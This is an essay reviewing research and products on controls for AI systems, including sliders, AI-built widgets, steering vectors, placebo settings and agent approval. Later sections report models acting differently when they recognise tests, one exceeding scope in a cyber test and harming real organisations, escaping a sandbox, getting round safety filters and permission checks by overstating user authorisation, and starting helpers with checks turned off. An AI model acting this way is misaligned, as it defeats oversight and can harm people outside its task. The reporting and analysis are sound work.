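Microsoft's withdrawal of the styles shows the risk of relying on a company's settings. Users who had learned which style suited which task could no longer use that knowledge, while a saved prompt could still work with another model, though perhaps less well. The withdrawal doesn't show that people disliked the styles, since Microsoft also renamed and redesigned the chatbot.

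### Shortcuts and shorter prompts

Logs of real use come closer than any of these product changes to showing how a control affects what people do. In *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI*, Torricelli, Martino and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 145,000 prompts from two image-generation platforms, Stable Diffusion and Pick-a-Pic, to find out how often people tried new concepts and how often they returned to earlier ones.

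People tended to explore new topics, but the platforms differed sharply. Features that drew attention away from writing prompts and offered shortcuts for generating variants of an image were associated with less detailed prompts and considerably less exploration of new concepts.

This fits the fixation that Subramonyam and colleagues warned about. If a button produces another version of the same castle, a person may keep pressing it and never think to ask for a lighthouse.

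The logs are not enough to establish that the shortcuts caused the difference, because the platforms also differed in scope and other features, and people weren't assigned to them at random, so they may have attracted different users. Suppose designers write 20-word prompts and casual users write 8-word prompts on every platform. A platform where 80 percent of users are designers will average 17.6 words per prompt, and one with shortcut buttons where 20 percent are designers will average 10.4, even if the buttons don't change anyone's behaviour.

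Someone making an illustration for a client has a reason to describe it in detail, while someone trying out a free website may just want to see what happens. People may also press a variant button because they already like the image and want to explore less, in which case the button isn't what reduced their exploration.

A person who presses a variant button ten times may look carefully at ten compositions, even though the prompt log contains only one idea. This could be useful exploration for an artist choosing a composition, but fixation for one who hasn't yet decided on a subject.

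To tell these explanations apart, a company could give a variant button to a randomly chosen half of one platform's users. Researchers could then compare the two groups' prompts and ask independent judges to compare the range and quality of the images each group kept.

### What companies' decisions can show

Usage figures are an incomplete test of whether a control is useful. OpenAI removed a mode called Thinking-Light when it reorganised ChatGPT's model menu. The WinCentral reported that fewer than 1 percent of paid subscribers used it. The rest may have found the default good enough, misunderstood the mode's name or never opened the menu. The few who used it every day may have found it very useful.

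Cost gives companies another reason to add or remove controls. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 500 tokens of thinking cost 2 cents and 10,000 cost 40 cents. A developer who pays by the token pays that difference, but the company covers most of it for users on a monthly subscription. An effort setting can therefore reduce the company's costs even if it doesn't improve the answers.

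An effort setting can also help sell subscriptions. OpenAI reserved the slider for paying customers, and the dialog for the free Think button offers an upgrade to Plus beside the option to turn on deeper reasoning. The slider's place in the product reflects the company's pricing as well as its users' needs.

Temperature settings can also create support problems. If low temperatures make a reasoning model loop, some developers will report a broken model without suspecting their own setting. Removing the setting prevents those complaints but also takes it away from people who used it well.

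Watermarking can create a less obvious conflict between safety measures and user control. Anthropic puts a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can detect, into text from Claude. The Blopig post explains that this kind of watermark depends on the random draw of each word. Anthropic warns that text from several older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for removing the settings, and it had already removed them from Opus 4.7 months before its *Claude Platform release notes* recorded that model's text carrying the watermark. Still, a company that needs to watermark its text has a reason to control the random draw, whether or not developers find temperature useful.

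OpenAI moved from a toggle to a slider within eleven months, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from one design. The company may have learned that people wanted more levels, or the newer models may have made more levels practical. To measure the slider's benefit, OpenAI could give it to a random half of its subscribers and compare the two groups on how long people took to get a correct answer, how often they asked again and how much computing they used. OpenAI's announcement includes error rates for the new models, but no such comparison for the slider.

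## Having the AI build the control

OpenAI can offer millions of people the same slider for thinking time because they all wait for answers. No company would design a slider for the spacing of one list in one unfinished program. But an AI that writes software can build that slider on request, even for someone who needs it for only ten minutes.

### Asking for a slider

The method has four steps:

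1. The person describes the goal in words, such as "this list looks too spread out".
2. The AI writes a small tool with the controls that seem relevant, perhaps a single slider for the space between rows.
3. The person moves the slider and watches the list change.
4. The chosen value goes back into the program as an exact specification, such as 6 pixels.

The person could have typed "6 pixels" at the start, but had no way of knowing that 6 was the right number.

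Slint (2026), a company that makes a toolkit for building user interfaces, described a case like this on 30 November, when it announced a plugin for AI coding assistants. Its team thought a list of elements in a visual editor they were working on had too much padding and showed too few items. They used the plugin to add a slider, and the designer adjusted the spacing until the list held as much as possible without looking cramped. The company says this took less than ten minutes and could have been "an hour of back-and-forth between designer and developer".

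This account of one job comes from a vendor's post promoting the product, and nobody measured the hour. The comparison is also with a designer asking a developer for changes, so it doesn't show how long it would have taken the designer to get the same result by prompting an AI. Still, a slider is well suited to adjusting one visible quality by eye.

Building a control also takes time, so it saves time overall only if the person tries enough values. Suppose the AI takes three minutes to build a slider, and each try takes 5 seconds with the slider and 45 seconds with a prompt. The slider saves 40 seconds per try, so by the fifth try it has saved more time than it took to build. Someone who already knows they want 6 pixels is better off typing that in a prompt.

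### Widgets for editing charts

*DynaVis* (Vaithilingam, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-built widgets for editing charts. When a user types "move the legend to the left", DynaVis edits the chart and adds a dropdown with other legend positions. The user can also press a "+" button to ask for a widget without changing the chart yet.

The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, writes the code for each widget. One part of the code draws the widget on the screen, and another changes the matching property in the chart's specification, a structured text that describes the whole chart. The widget then works without the model, so moving it changes the chart immediately.

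In the experiment, 24 people made five edits to one chart with DynaVis and five to another with a version that couldn't build widgets. Both versions accepted typed commands and had ready-made widgets for basics such as the title.

| | Without AI-built widgets | With AI-built widgets |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for five edits | 7 min 22 s | 6 min 36 s |
| Average number of typed commands | 8.4 | 2.67 |
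| Average uses of AI-built widgets | none | 13.25 |
| People who failed to complete an edit | 7 | 2 |
| Average rating for ease, out of 7 | 5.13 | 6.26 |

All but one participant preferred DynaVis, although the difference in time wasn't statistically significant. People probably spent some of the time they saved on trying more values. The tasks encouraged this, for example by having them try several line widths and pick the best, so the experiment suited widgets better than a list of fixed edits would have.

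People typed something like "Change the stroke width to 5" when they wanted an edit, but only something like "change date range" when they wanted a widget, since they didn't have to state an amount. Ten people typed a command for the broad edit and then fine-tuned it with the widget. Nine others asked the AI only for widgets and made every edit by hand. One person used only typed commands and found them simpler.

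Widgets also seemed more reliable. Without them, 18 people had at least one typed edit go wrong, while nine people using DynaVis got at least one faulty widget. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest this is because the model rewrites the whole specification for a typed edit and can change something unrelated. A widget's code changes only one or a few properties.

But DynaVis users also typed fewer commands, which gave the model fewer chances to fail. If every command had a 15 percent chance of failing, 8.4 commands would produce at least one failure about 74 percent of the time, and 2.67 commands about 35 percent of the time. The actual shares were 75 and 38 percent. This comparison assumes that the 2.67 includes requests for widgets. Better evidence comes from the edits that people failed to complete. Nearly all of these failed because the model wrote a date in the wrong format, a mistake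 it seemed to make less often when writing a widget.

### When prompts were faster

Combining prompts with graphical controls doesn't always save time. In *A Hybrid GUI-LLM Interface Paradigm for 3D Scene Customisation*, Valadez, Avina and Signer (2026) asked 12 people to change the appearance of a 3D model of a Tokyo district with about 15,000 buildings. None of them used 3D software often. They did four tasks with graphical controls, four with prompts and four with both, in varying orders.

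The panel had dropdowns and fields for choosing buildings and changing their colour, size or position. When someone typed a prompt, the model Mistral Small 3.2 filled in the same panel for them. The AI therefore selected and adjusted controls from a fixed set, whereas DynaVis writes new ones.

| | Graphical controls | Prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 202.2 s | 134.5 s | 164.5 s |
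| People who preferred it | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| People who felt most in control with it | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| People who thought it most efficient | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Prompts were significantly faster than graphical controls. The hybrid's time fell between the two and didn't differ significantly from either after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet eight people preferred the hybrid, and ten ranked prompts last.

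Interface theory suggests that typing an instruction and then making a few adjustments with controls should work better than either method alone, but it wasn't faster. The tasks may explain why. "Make all school buildings blue" already works as a prompt and leaves no amount to adjust. A task such as making the schools stand out without hiding the hospitals would have left more to adjust with the controls.

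The graphical controls also lacked immediate feedback, because people had to press a button to redraw the scene after a change. The controls took practice, too. People who used them in their first session averaged 287 seconds per task, compared with 169 for people who used them in their last. With prompts, the averages were 129 and 120 seconds.

Prompts were fastest even though the model's settings needed correction in 33 of 48 tasks. However, the researchers stopped the timer when the model's reply was unusable. The model's mistakes probably contributed to prompting's low ranking. In the prompt-only version, a person could see a wrong setting on the panel but had to type another prompt to fix it. A more accurate model might make prompting faster and more popular.

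People noticed 27 of the 33 mistakes. Those who had started with graphical controls or the hybrid caught 93 percent, compared with 54 percent for those who had started with prompts. Using the panel first may have taught the first group what a correct setting looked like, but with so few people the difference could be chance (*p* = .058).

In a final task with no time limit, 10 of the 12 chose to use both methods. They typically began with a prompt and then adjusted the result by hand.

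### When the model makes the final edit

A DynaVis widget changes the chart directly. Some newer products have panels that look similar but send a request to a model, which rewrites the program. Users can easily miss the difference because the preview may respond instantly in both cases.

One of these products is v0, Vercel's AI tool for building websites and apps. According to Vercel's *Design mode*, the documentation for its editing panel, a user clicks an element, adjusts its font, colour or spacing, and sees the change at once in a preview. To keep the change, the user clicks Apply, which sends the edits to the chat for the model to generate a new version of the project. The user can find the right value quickly, but depends on the model to put it in the right place and change nothing else.

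Several users reported problems with this last step in March 2026. Richards (2026), in *Why v0 Design Mode applies unsolicited changes to surrounding elements*, described setting one piece of text to 35-pixel bold Roboto and telling v0 to change nothing else, but the styling of surrounding components changed too. Sfallman 9089 (2026), in *v0 Design Mode edits not applying or persisting after clicking Apply*, reported that the edits did not seem to reach the AI agent and disappeared when the page reloaded.

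Others objected to involving a model at all. In *How to save and persist edits in v0 design mode*, jayhilwig (2026) expected the panel to work like Photoshop, where changing a font size requires no further step. In a later post, *New Design Mode*, a user complained that changing a single heading had sometimes cost nearly $1.50.

A few complaints can't show how common these faults are, and another user blamed the disappearing edits on a troubled update. But the faults follow from the design, since a model that rewrites code can change too much or too little. Users can compare the new version with the old one and go back if they notice the problem. The panel used to work differently, with free adjustments and a save button to keep them, according to Vercel's earlier documentation.

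Lovable, a similar product, has moved further from adjustable controls. Lovable's *Introducing Visual Edits* advertised a panel for making instant changes without a prompt, but the later documentation, *Visual edits*, explains that every update went through the company's AI agent. Lovable has since replaced the panel with a toolbar, described in *Edit from the preview*. Users can still edit text in place, but for most other changes they point at an element and describe what they want. For example, Lovable suggests asking the AI to "round the corners more". The user identifies the corners by pointing, but the model decides how much to round them.

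Figma, which makes design software, began a limited test of visual editing for existing code on 28 May 2026. A designer adjusts an element's properties, and an AI agent finds and edits the code, according to CMSWire's *Figma Make Brings Visual Editing to Live Codebases*. VentureBeat's *Are designers the new SWEs?* explains that the designer then submits the changes as a pull request, a proposal that goes through automated checks and code review before it joins the main code. A reviewer could catch an unwanted change but may not know which changes the designer intended.

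Simple edits don't need a model. Replit's *Visual Editor* writes changes to text, colour and spacing straight into the source code and sends only complicated changes to the AI agent. If a user has already chosen 35 pixels, passing the number through a model only adds cost, delay and a chance of error.

A Warmth slider for an email needs a model, because the text has no warmth value for the slider to change. AI-built controls are therefore likely to be most dependable for things that already have numerical settings, such as layouts, charts and calculations.

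### Calculators in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can now include controls in its answers, a feature OpenAI calls Intelligent UI and lists guidance for in its help index, *ChatGPT*. The columnist Kim Komando describes an example in *Make ChatGPT build you a calculator instead of giving you a lecture* (2026). Komando asked whether a sister should take a weekend consulting job, and ChatGPT wrote a paragraph about work-life balance. When Komando asked for a calculator instead, it produced sliders for hours, pay, taxes and mileage.

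The job paid $30 an hour for two five-hour days, with an hour's drive each way. The calculation subtracts $90 for tax and $55 for petrol and parking from the $300 in pay. This leaves $155 for 14 hours of working and driving, or $11.07 an hour, and the sister turned the job down.

A written answer could have given the same figure, but the sliders are more useful for the next question, such as what rate would make the job worthwhile. Under the same assumptions, the sister would need to charge about $48 to take home $20 an hour. Someone can find that rate by moving a slider until the result reaches $20, without doing the algebra or asking again.

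Komando's suggested prompt also has ChatGPT show the formula so that the user can check it. This is sensible because a slider can respond smoothly even when the calculation behind it is wrong. For example, if the sister could deduct the $55 before paying tax, the result would be $12.25 an hour, but the user couldn't tell which assumption the calculator made just by moving the sliders.

According to Komando, the feature doesn't work in voice mode or with the Pro reasoning option, a "Simple" layout setting turns most of it off, and the sliders don't carry over to a new chat.

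### Who chooses the sliders

Komando's prompt listed the sliders to build. When a person gives only a goal, the AI decides which qualities they can adjust, and it may leave out the one that matters most. Slint's team had already decided that padding was the problem, so they got a spacing slider. Smaller text might also have fitted more items into the list, but someone moving a spacing slider has no particular reason to think of changing the text size.

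The AI makes many more of these choices in an Autodesk tool for editing visual effects such as fire and fountains, described in *Elemental Alchemist* (Monteiro, Atherton and colleagues, 2026). When a user types a goal such as "make it playful", GPT-4o creates a panel with three levels of controls: broad concepts such as vibrancy, more specific attributes such as colour saturation, and technical settings such as how quickly new particles appear. Moving a control at one level also moves the related ones at other levels.

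GPT-4o also decides how much each control contributes to the one above it. In one example, vibrancy depends on colour saturation, with a weight of 0.6, and on variation in opacity, with a weight of 0.4:

vibrancy = 0.6 × saturation + 0.4 × opacity variation.

Suppose both start at 0.5, which makes vibrancy 0.5. Dragging vibrancy up to 0.8 raises both to 0.8. But raising saturation alone to 1 also gives a vibrancy of 0.8, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The same slider position can therefore stand for two effects that look quite different, because of weights the user never saw.

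The ranges can be restrictive too. Each slider starts at the current value and runs towards the goal GPT-4o infers. Someone who asks for a more intense fire gets sliders that only make it more intense, so they can't find out whether a calmer fire would suit the scene better.

Ten people with no experience in visual effects tried the tool and rated their satisfaction with the results at 4.5 out of 5. But they had no other interface to compare it with, so the study can't show whether the panel worked better than prompts alone. Participants used the middle level of controls most. The panel didn't replace prompts, since participants typed 154 of them while making 30 effects, or about five per effect. Some labels were unclear, and one participant didn't know what "balance glow" meant.

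Five professionals from Autodesk also tried the tool and liked seeing only the relevant settings. But they wanted more say over the panel, including being able to see how the controls were linked and set their own ranges.

One remedy is to let people ask for the controls they want. DynaVis has a "+" button for this, and one Elemental Alchemist user typed "add attribute where I can control the frequency of sparkle". But people have to notice that a control is missing and describe it, which brings back the recall problem that a panel is supposed to solve. None of these studies measured how often people noticed that a useful control was missing.

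Readable code also helps by showing what a control does. Slint's plugin produces code that a developer can review, and Komando's formula does much the same for someone who can't program. Both are less helpful for finding what the AI left out, because a reader of the formula has to think of wear on the car to notice that it's missing.

Prompting alongside the panel lets people question the AI's choices. Slint's designer could have asked, "What else would fit more items on the screen?" When they weren't sure how to start, several participants in the 3D study used prompts like this to see what the system would suggest. But a new prompt can undo careful work. One of the Autodesk professionals complained that it was too easy to override earlier settings, and several wanted to lock the values they had chosen.

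## Whether such controls help people oversee AI

A person can like a control that doesn't help them oversee an AI system. For example, someone whose AI agent answers routine emails and deletes old ones can like every setting on the screen while the agent deletes a contract they need.

A control for oversight has to meet five requirements. A setting labelled "Ask before sending" shows what each one involves:

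- The control does what its label says. The agent asks before every email, including short replies.
- The user can check its effect. A list of sent messages would reveal any that went out without approval.
- It covers the behaviour that matters. If the user mainly fears losing files, a setting about sending doesn't help.
- It binds the system. The agent can't get round the setting, for example by passing the email to a helper program that doesn't have it.
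- The user can undo it. This includes what the agent did as well as the setting, and since an email is hard to take back, the agent has to ask first.

A Warmth slider can be useful even if it fails several of these, but an oversight control that fails one may do harm, because a user who trusts it has less reason to keep watching the AI.

### A dashboard of what the chatbot assumes

Chatbots adjust their answers to what they infer about the user, usually without showing it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a system designed to make this visible. A dashboard beside the chat showed the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. Users could click an arrow to pin a value such as "male" at 100 or 0 percent, and the chatbot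 then rewrote its answer. The model was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model now several generations old.

The dashboard's estimates came from linear probes. To read a user's gender, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the latest message and took the model's activations at that point. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then turns the total, *t*, into a confidence:

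confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)).

A total of 0 gives 50 percent, and a total of 2 gives 88 percent.

To change an attribute, the system added a steering vector at ten of the model's layers. The researchers took this vector from a second set of probes, which they had trained on the activations at the end of the user's own message. They tested both sets on questions whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, the model wrote two answers, steered towards opposite kinds of user, and GPT-4 had to tell which was which:

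| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display probes: attribute read correctly | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Display probes: answers changed as intended | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: attribute read correctly | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Control probes: answers changed as intended | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes that were better at reading an attribute were worse at changing it. TalkTuner therefore uses one direction to read an attribute and another to change it, so the number on the dashboard isn't exactly the quantity that the arrow changes. Each success rate is based on only 30 questions, and GPT-4 would have got about half of them right by guessing.

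Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard visible, and one with the dashboard and its controls. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. Over all turns, including the early ones when the model had little information about the user, it was right 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent for women.

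The probes had done much better in training, probably because the users in those conversations were language models instructed to make the attribute apparent. Real people asking about exercise have no reason to do that.

The 78 percent is also a poor measure of the dashboard's value for oversight, because it measures whether the display matches the user, and an overseer needs the display to match what the model is acting on. One man kept getting suggestions of dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. That counts as an error in the accuracy score, though the display had correctly explained the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. It would be more worrying if the display said "male", and so counted as correct, while the model went on recommending dresses.

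### What users found with the controls

The same man asked for a 10-day itinerary for the Maldives. When he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status, the chatbot cut the trip to 8 days. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after they set the user's status to low. Someone with little money might want a cheaper trip, but is unlikely to want false information about flights.

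Nearly half the participants found some kind of bias in the responses. Three noticed that answers became longer or more detailed when they set the gender to male, and one woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". The users changed one assumption, compared the answers and discovered something about the system that the researchers hadn't anticipated. A Warmth slider doesn't provide this kind of oversight.

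What they discovered is less clear. The model may already shorten trips for users who seem poor, so the control exposed a bias that affects ordinary users. Or the control may have affected the model more strongly than any normal conversation would, and so partly created the effect. A researcher could test this by having people mention a tight budget without using the controls, then counting how often the trip gets shorter. A single regenerated itinerary isn't enough evidence, because a second draft might have differed anyway.

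Without being asked, five participants compared the controls with prompting, and they preferred the controls for their simplicity. One didn't want to type "a super long prompt with all my information over and over again". But the experiment didn't measure whether the controls gave better answers than a sentence such as "I'm a man and I need a suit". A saved profile could also have spared users from retyping their information.

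The display was more useful for oversight than the controls were. A user can correct a chatbot's wrong assumption in words, but has to know about it first. Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to find out, because language models often give convincing but false explanations of their answers. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2023 on this, and newer models may explain their answers more accurately.

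Participants wanted to see what the model had inferred about them (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.0). Seven worried about privacy, and five said seeing the inferences was uncomfortable. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had judged them. Such accuracy is a risky basis for trust, because a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them a dangerous exercise plan.

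### Clarity and concepts built into the model

TalkTuner added its probes to a finished model. Guide Labs, an AI company, argues that a model has to be designed for this kind of control. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, the company objects that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use when it writes, and that pushing along two directions at once may not produce the sum of their effects. Its own model, announced in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), passes every prediction through a set of concepts that people can understand.

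In June, the company opened Clarity, a chatbot based on it, to invited users (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). Users can click on a piece of an answer to see which concepts the model used to write it and which training texts are most similar. A steering button lets them search for a concept and amplify or suppress it, and a panel shows the old and new answers together. In one demonstration, the user asks about African wildlife, gets an answer about land animals, and amplifies "Marine Sea Life" to get fish.

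Plant and Guo concede that a reworded prompt can often do the same. They make a stronger case for suppressing concepts, which prompts do less reliably. In their example, a chatbot describes a computer scientist and assumes the person is a man. After they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description is gender-neutral. They conclude that people can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring.

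This example fails the first requirement because a user can't tell from the label "Person-Role Nouns" that suppressing the concept will remove gender. Someone trying to reduce gender bias might never try it, and someone using it for another purpose might not expect the change. A gender-neutral description also doesn't show how the model would treat job applicants, since it could write "they" throughout and still rank a man's application above a woman's. To test for that, an employer would need to submit identical applications under different names and compare the rankings with the concept suppressed and unsuppressed.

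Clarity lets users check more than TalkTuner does. TalkTuner shows four preselected assumptions about the user, while Clarity links concepts to particular passages. If the model does pass every prediction through its concepts, the panel is more likely to show what produced an answer. But the launch post includes only demonstrations, not a user trial, so it provides no evidence of how many errors people would catch.

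### How developers use steering in safety tests

Before releasing a model, developers put it through simulated situations to see whether it will deceive people or help with harmful requests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To estimate the difference, developers can use steering vectors to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then repeat the tests and compare its behaviour.

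Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's findings, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set the system up. It had limited effects on other tests.

The result has two different explanations. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, in which case ordinary tests understate how often it would help with misuse. Or it may spot harmful requests partly by noticing that the situation looks contrived, which it would also notice in real use. In that case, the vector removed a useful defence, and the increase is weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use. thezvi thought the second explanation shouldn't be very difficult to test.

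The vector also may not have done what it was labeled as doing. Steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test, but had less effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. A developer who read only the transcripts could wrongly conclude that the model no longer suspected a test.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview had similar results. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those tests, suppressing test awareness and related representations increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with this suppression, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. But in Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception by more than it had in earlier models.

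The problem has become more pressing as models get better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November post by cheema (2026), reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. An investigator using interpretability tools produced the findings behind these figures, and a judge scored them. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

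A hypothetical example shows why that estimate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it treats as tests and 4 percent of those it doesn't. If it treats 43 percent of an audit's situations as tests, the audit will find a misbehaviour rate of 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 4 = 2.7 percent, while the rate in real use could be closer to 4 percent. If awareness doesn't affect behaviour, the audit's figure needs no such correction. We can't determine whether awareness affects behaviour from the 43 percent alone.

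Steering is better suited to oversight by developers than to a user's settings panel. A developer can run hundreds of transcripts, so a steering vector that works on average is informative even if it fails in many individual cases. The developer can also compare the results with unsteered runs and with other models, while a user has one conversation and usually nothing to compare it with.

Developers can also steer a model without the user's knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would modify users' queries and steer Claude Fable 5, without telling them, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi recounts that the company reversed this within 48 hours after an angry reaction and now visibly routes such requests to an older model. According to an 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card*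 (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the card had previously described an initial version of these safeguards. Under the first plan, a user who got a poor answer couldn't have told whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had steered it. People with access to a model's internal controls can also weaken its safety training, so developers have reason to be careful about who gets that access.

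### Settings that satisfy people while doing nothing

TalkTuner's users liked its controls, and the controls changed the answers, but people can also like controls that don't work. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) studied settings for social media feeds, where users can't easily tell whether a setting works. In an interview study and an online study, people were more satisfied with a feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked.

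When a setting didn't do what people expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting worked at random. This could be a serious problem for oversight, because someone who thinks they have misused a safety setting will adjust it again and may never report that it is broken.

In a much larger experiment, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a far weaker effect (*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*). They randomly assigned 762 people to Twitter feeds with different settings. Some got a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some got an identical slider that showed a random selection at each position, and some got no slider. After browsing for a minute, everyone rated how satisfied and in control they felt.

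The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. In the earlier research, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the old slider may have helped by accident, because the 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time and moving the slider gave people more to read. People in the new experiment could keep scrolling.

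The average effect was small partly because few people used the slider. Of the 226 people given the fake one, 64 used it. Among those 64, the researchers estimate that the chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 percent and that satisfaction rose slightly. The working slider had about the same effect. Two follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found little difference in satisfaction.

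So a fake control probably doesn't please people nearly as much as the 2018 result suggested. The lesson for oversight still holds, because people who used the fake slider felt roughly as much in control as people who used the real one, so their feelings didn't indicate which slider worked. An experiment on steering sliders could include a slider that produces another draft at random. If people felt equally in control with it, high ratings for the real slider would be weak evidence that steering had given them control.

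### Approving and limiting an agent's work

Much of this research concerns a single answer or a feed. An agent working through an inbox may take hundreds of steps, and its user needs a way to intervene between the request and the result. The user could edit the agent's plan before it starts, approve steps as it works, or set how much it may do without asking, which is called adjustable autonomy.

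An editable plan gives users something concrete to correct, like the steps they can edit in the spreadsheet assistant that Terry and colleagues discuss. But in the 2026 study that used a 3D model of Tokyo, participants missed nearly a fifth of the AI's mistakes, even with a short panel and a clear task. An agent's plan for a day's work would be longer, and its mistakes would be less obvious.

Approving each step is more thorough but takes time. Three hundred approvals at 10 seconds each take 50 minutes. After approving the first hundred harmless steps, a person may well stop reading the requests and so miss a harmful one.

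An autonomy slider could reduce the number of questions by having the agent ask only when it is unsure. This requires a reliable estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. Subramani describes one way to estimate this for tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. The method decodes a provisional answer at each layer of the model and compares it with the final one, on the theory that an answer that forms gradually is more trustworthy than one that appears at the last layer. A classifier turns these comparisons into a probability that the call is correct. In Subramani's tests, this worked better than the baseline methods, especially in high-risk settings.

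Even a perfect estimate wouldn't tell the agent when to ask. Suppose a correct action is worth 1 unit, a wrong one costs *c* units, and leaving the matter alone is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, acting without approval is worthwhile on average only when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which means *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Filing a newsletter in the wrong folder might do as much harm as filing it correctly does good, so the agent should act if it is more than 50 percent sure. Deleting the only copy of a contract by mistake might do 99 times as much harm as a correct deletion does good, so the agent should be more than 99 percent sure. A single slider set to 90 percent would make the agent ask about newsletters when it is 80 percent sure and delete contracts when it is 95 percent sure. The user would do better with a separate setting for each kind of action, or a rule that deletions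 always need approval.

### What a slider can say about a goal or a prohibition

Sliders can express limits and priorities within a goal. Kasbah's users set a minimum price for a CD, and an agent's user could set a spending limit of $200 or give speed more weight than cost. But the goal usually needs words. The instruction "Answer the routine messages" depends on what counts as routine, and the user may want to explain that messages from their landlord don't count.

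A slider is a poor way to set a prohibition because a prohibition has no intermediate settings. An agent set to delete less is still allowed to delete something. A switch is a better fit, and it can be very effective if it blocks the only way to do what is prohibited. An agent without access to a payment system can't spend money, however it interprets its instructions.

A switch blocks a particular kind of action, but people often want to prevent an outcome however it might come about. The instruction "Don't let anyone outside the company learn about the merger" covers emails, shared calendars and hints in replies about other subjects. A user could block all outgoing email, but then the agent couldn't answer customers. A written instruction can state the whole prohibition, though the agent may not comply with it.

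A 2026 incident shows the value of removing a model's means of causing harm, such as internet access. The UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. The model also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general release models. With internet access off, the model might still have misjudged the scope as often, but it could not have affected anyone outside the test as long as the isolation held.

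A sandbox, the closed environment an AI system is supposed to work in, doesn't always contain the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an outside partner's test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these incidents, which occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs the company monitored. That could still mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs. Even if the main agent obeys an approval setting, the setting doesn't control the whole system if that agent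 can start helpers without it.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore written constraints. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers both users who approve steps as an agent works and system prompts that contain approval rules. A rule in a prompt depends on the model recognising when it applies, so a control built into the software, such as a button the user must click before any email is sent, is safer for actions that are easy to identify and hard to reverse. Prompts are still needed for actions that no programmer could list in advance.

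### Steering vectors

The best argument for steering vectors as an oversight control is that they can make changes that prompts can't. A user who prompts a model to ignore the fact that it is being tested has to mention the test, whereas a vector can act on the model's awareness of the test without adding text to the conversation. A probe can also reveal assumptions that don't appear in the model's output, such as one about the user's gender.

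The labels on these controls are not always dependable. A steering vector can work well on average and still have the opposite effect in many individual cases, or change something its label doesn't mention. When the trait shows in the text, a user can check for this by comparing drafts. A slider labelled Honesty would be much harder to check, because a false answer can read exactly like a true one, so the user would already need to know the truth.

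These controls cover only behaviour for which someone has thought to find a direction in the model's activations. An agent that deletes a contract may be trying to help, with nothing unusual in its activations for honesty or malice. In that case, adjusting those traits would not prevent the deletion.

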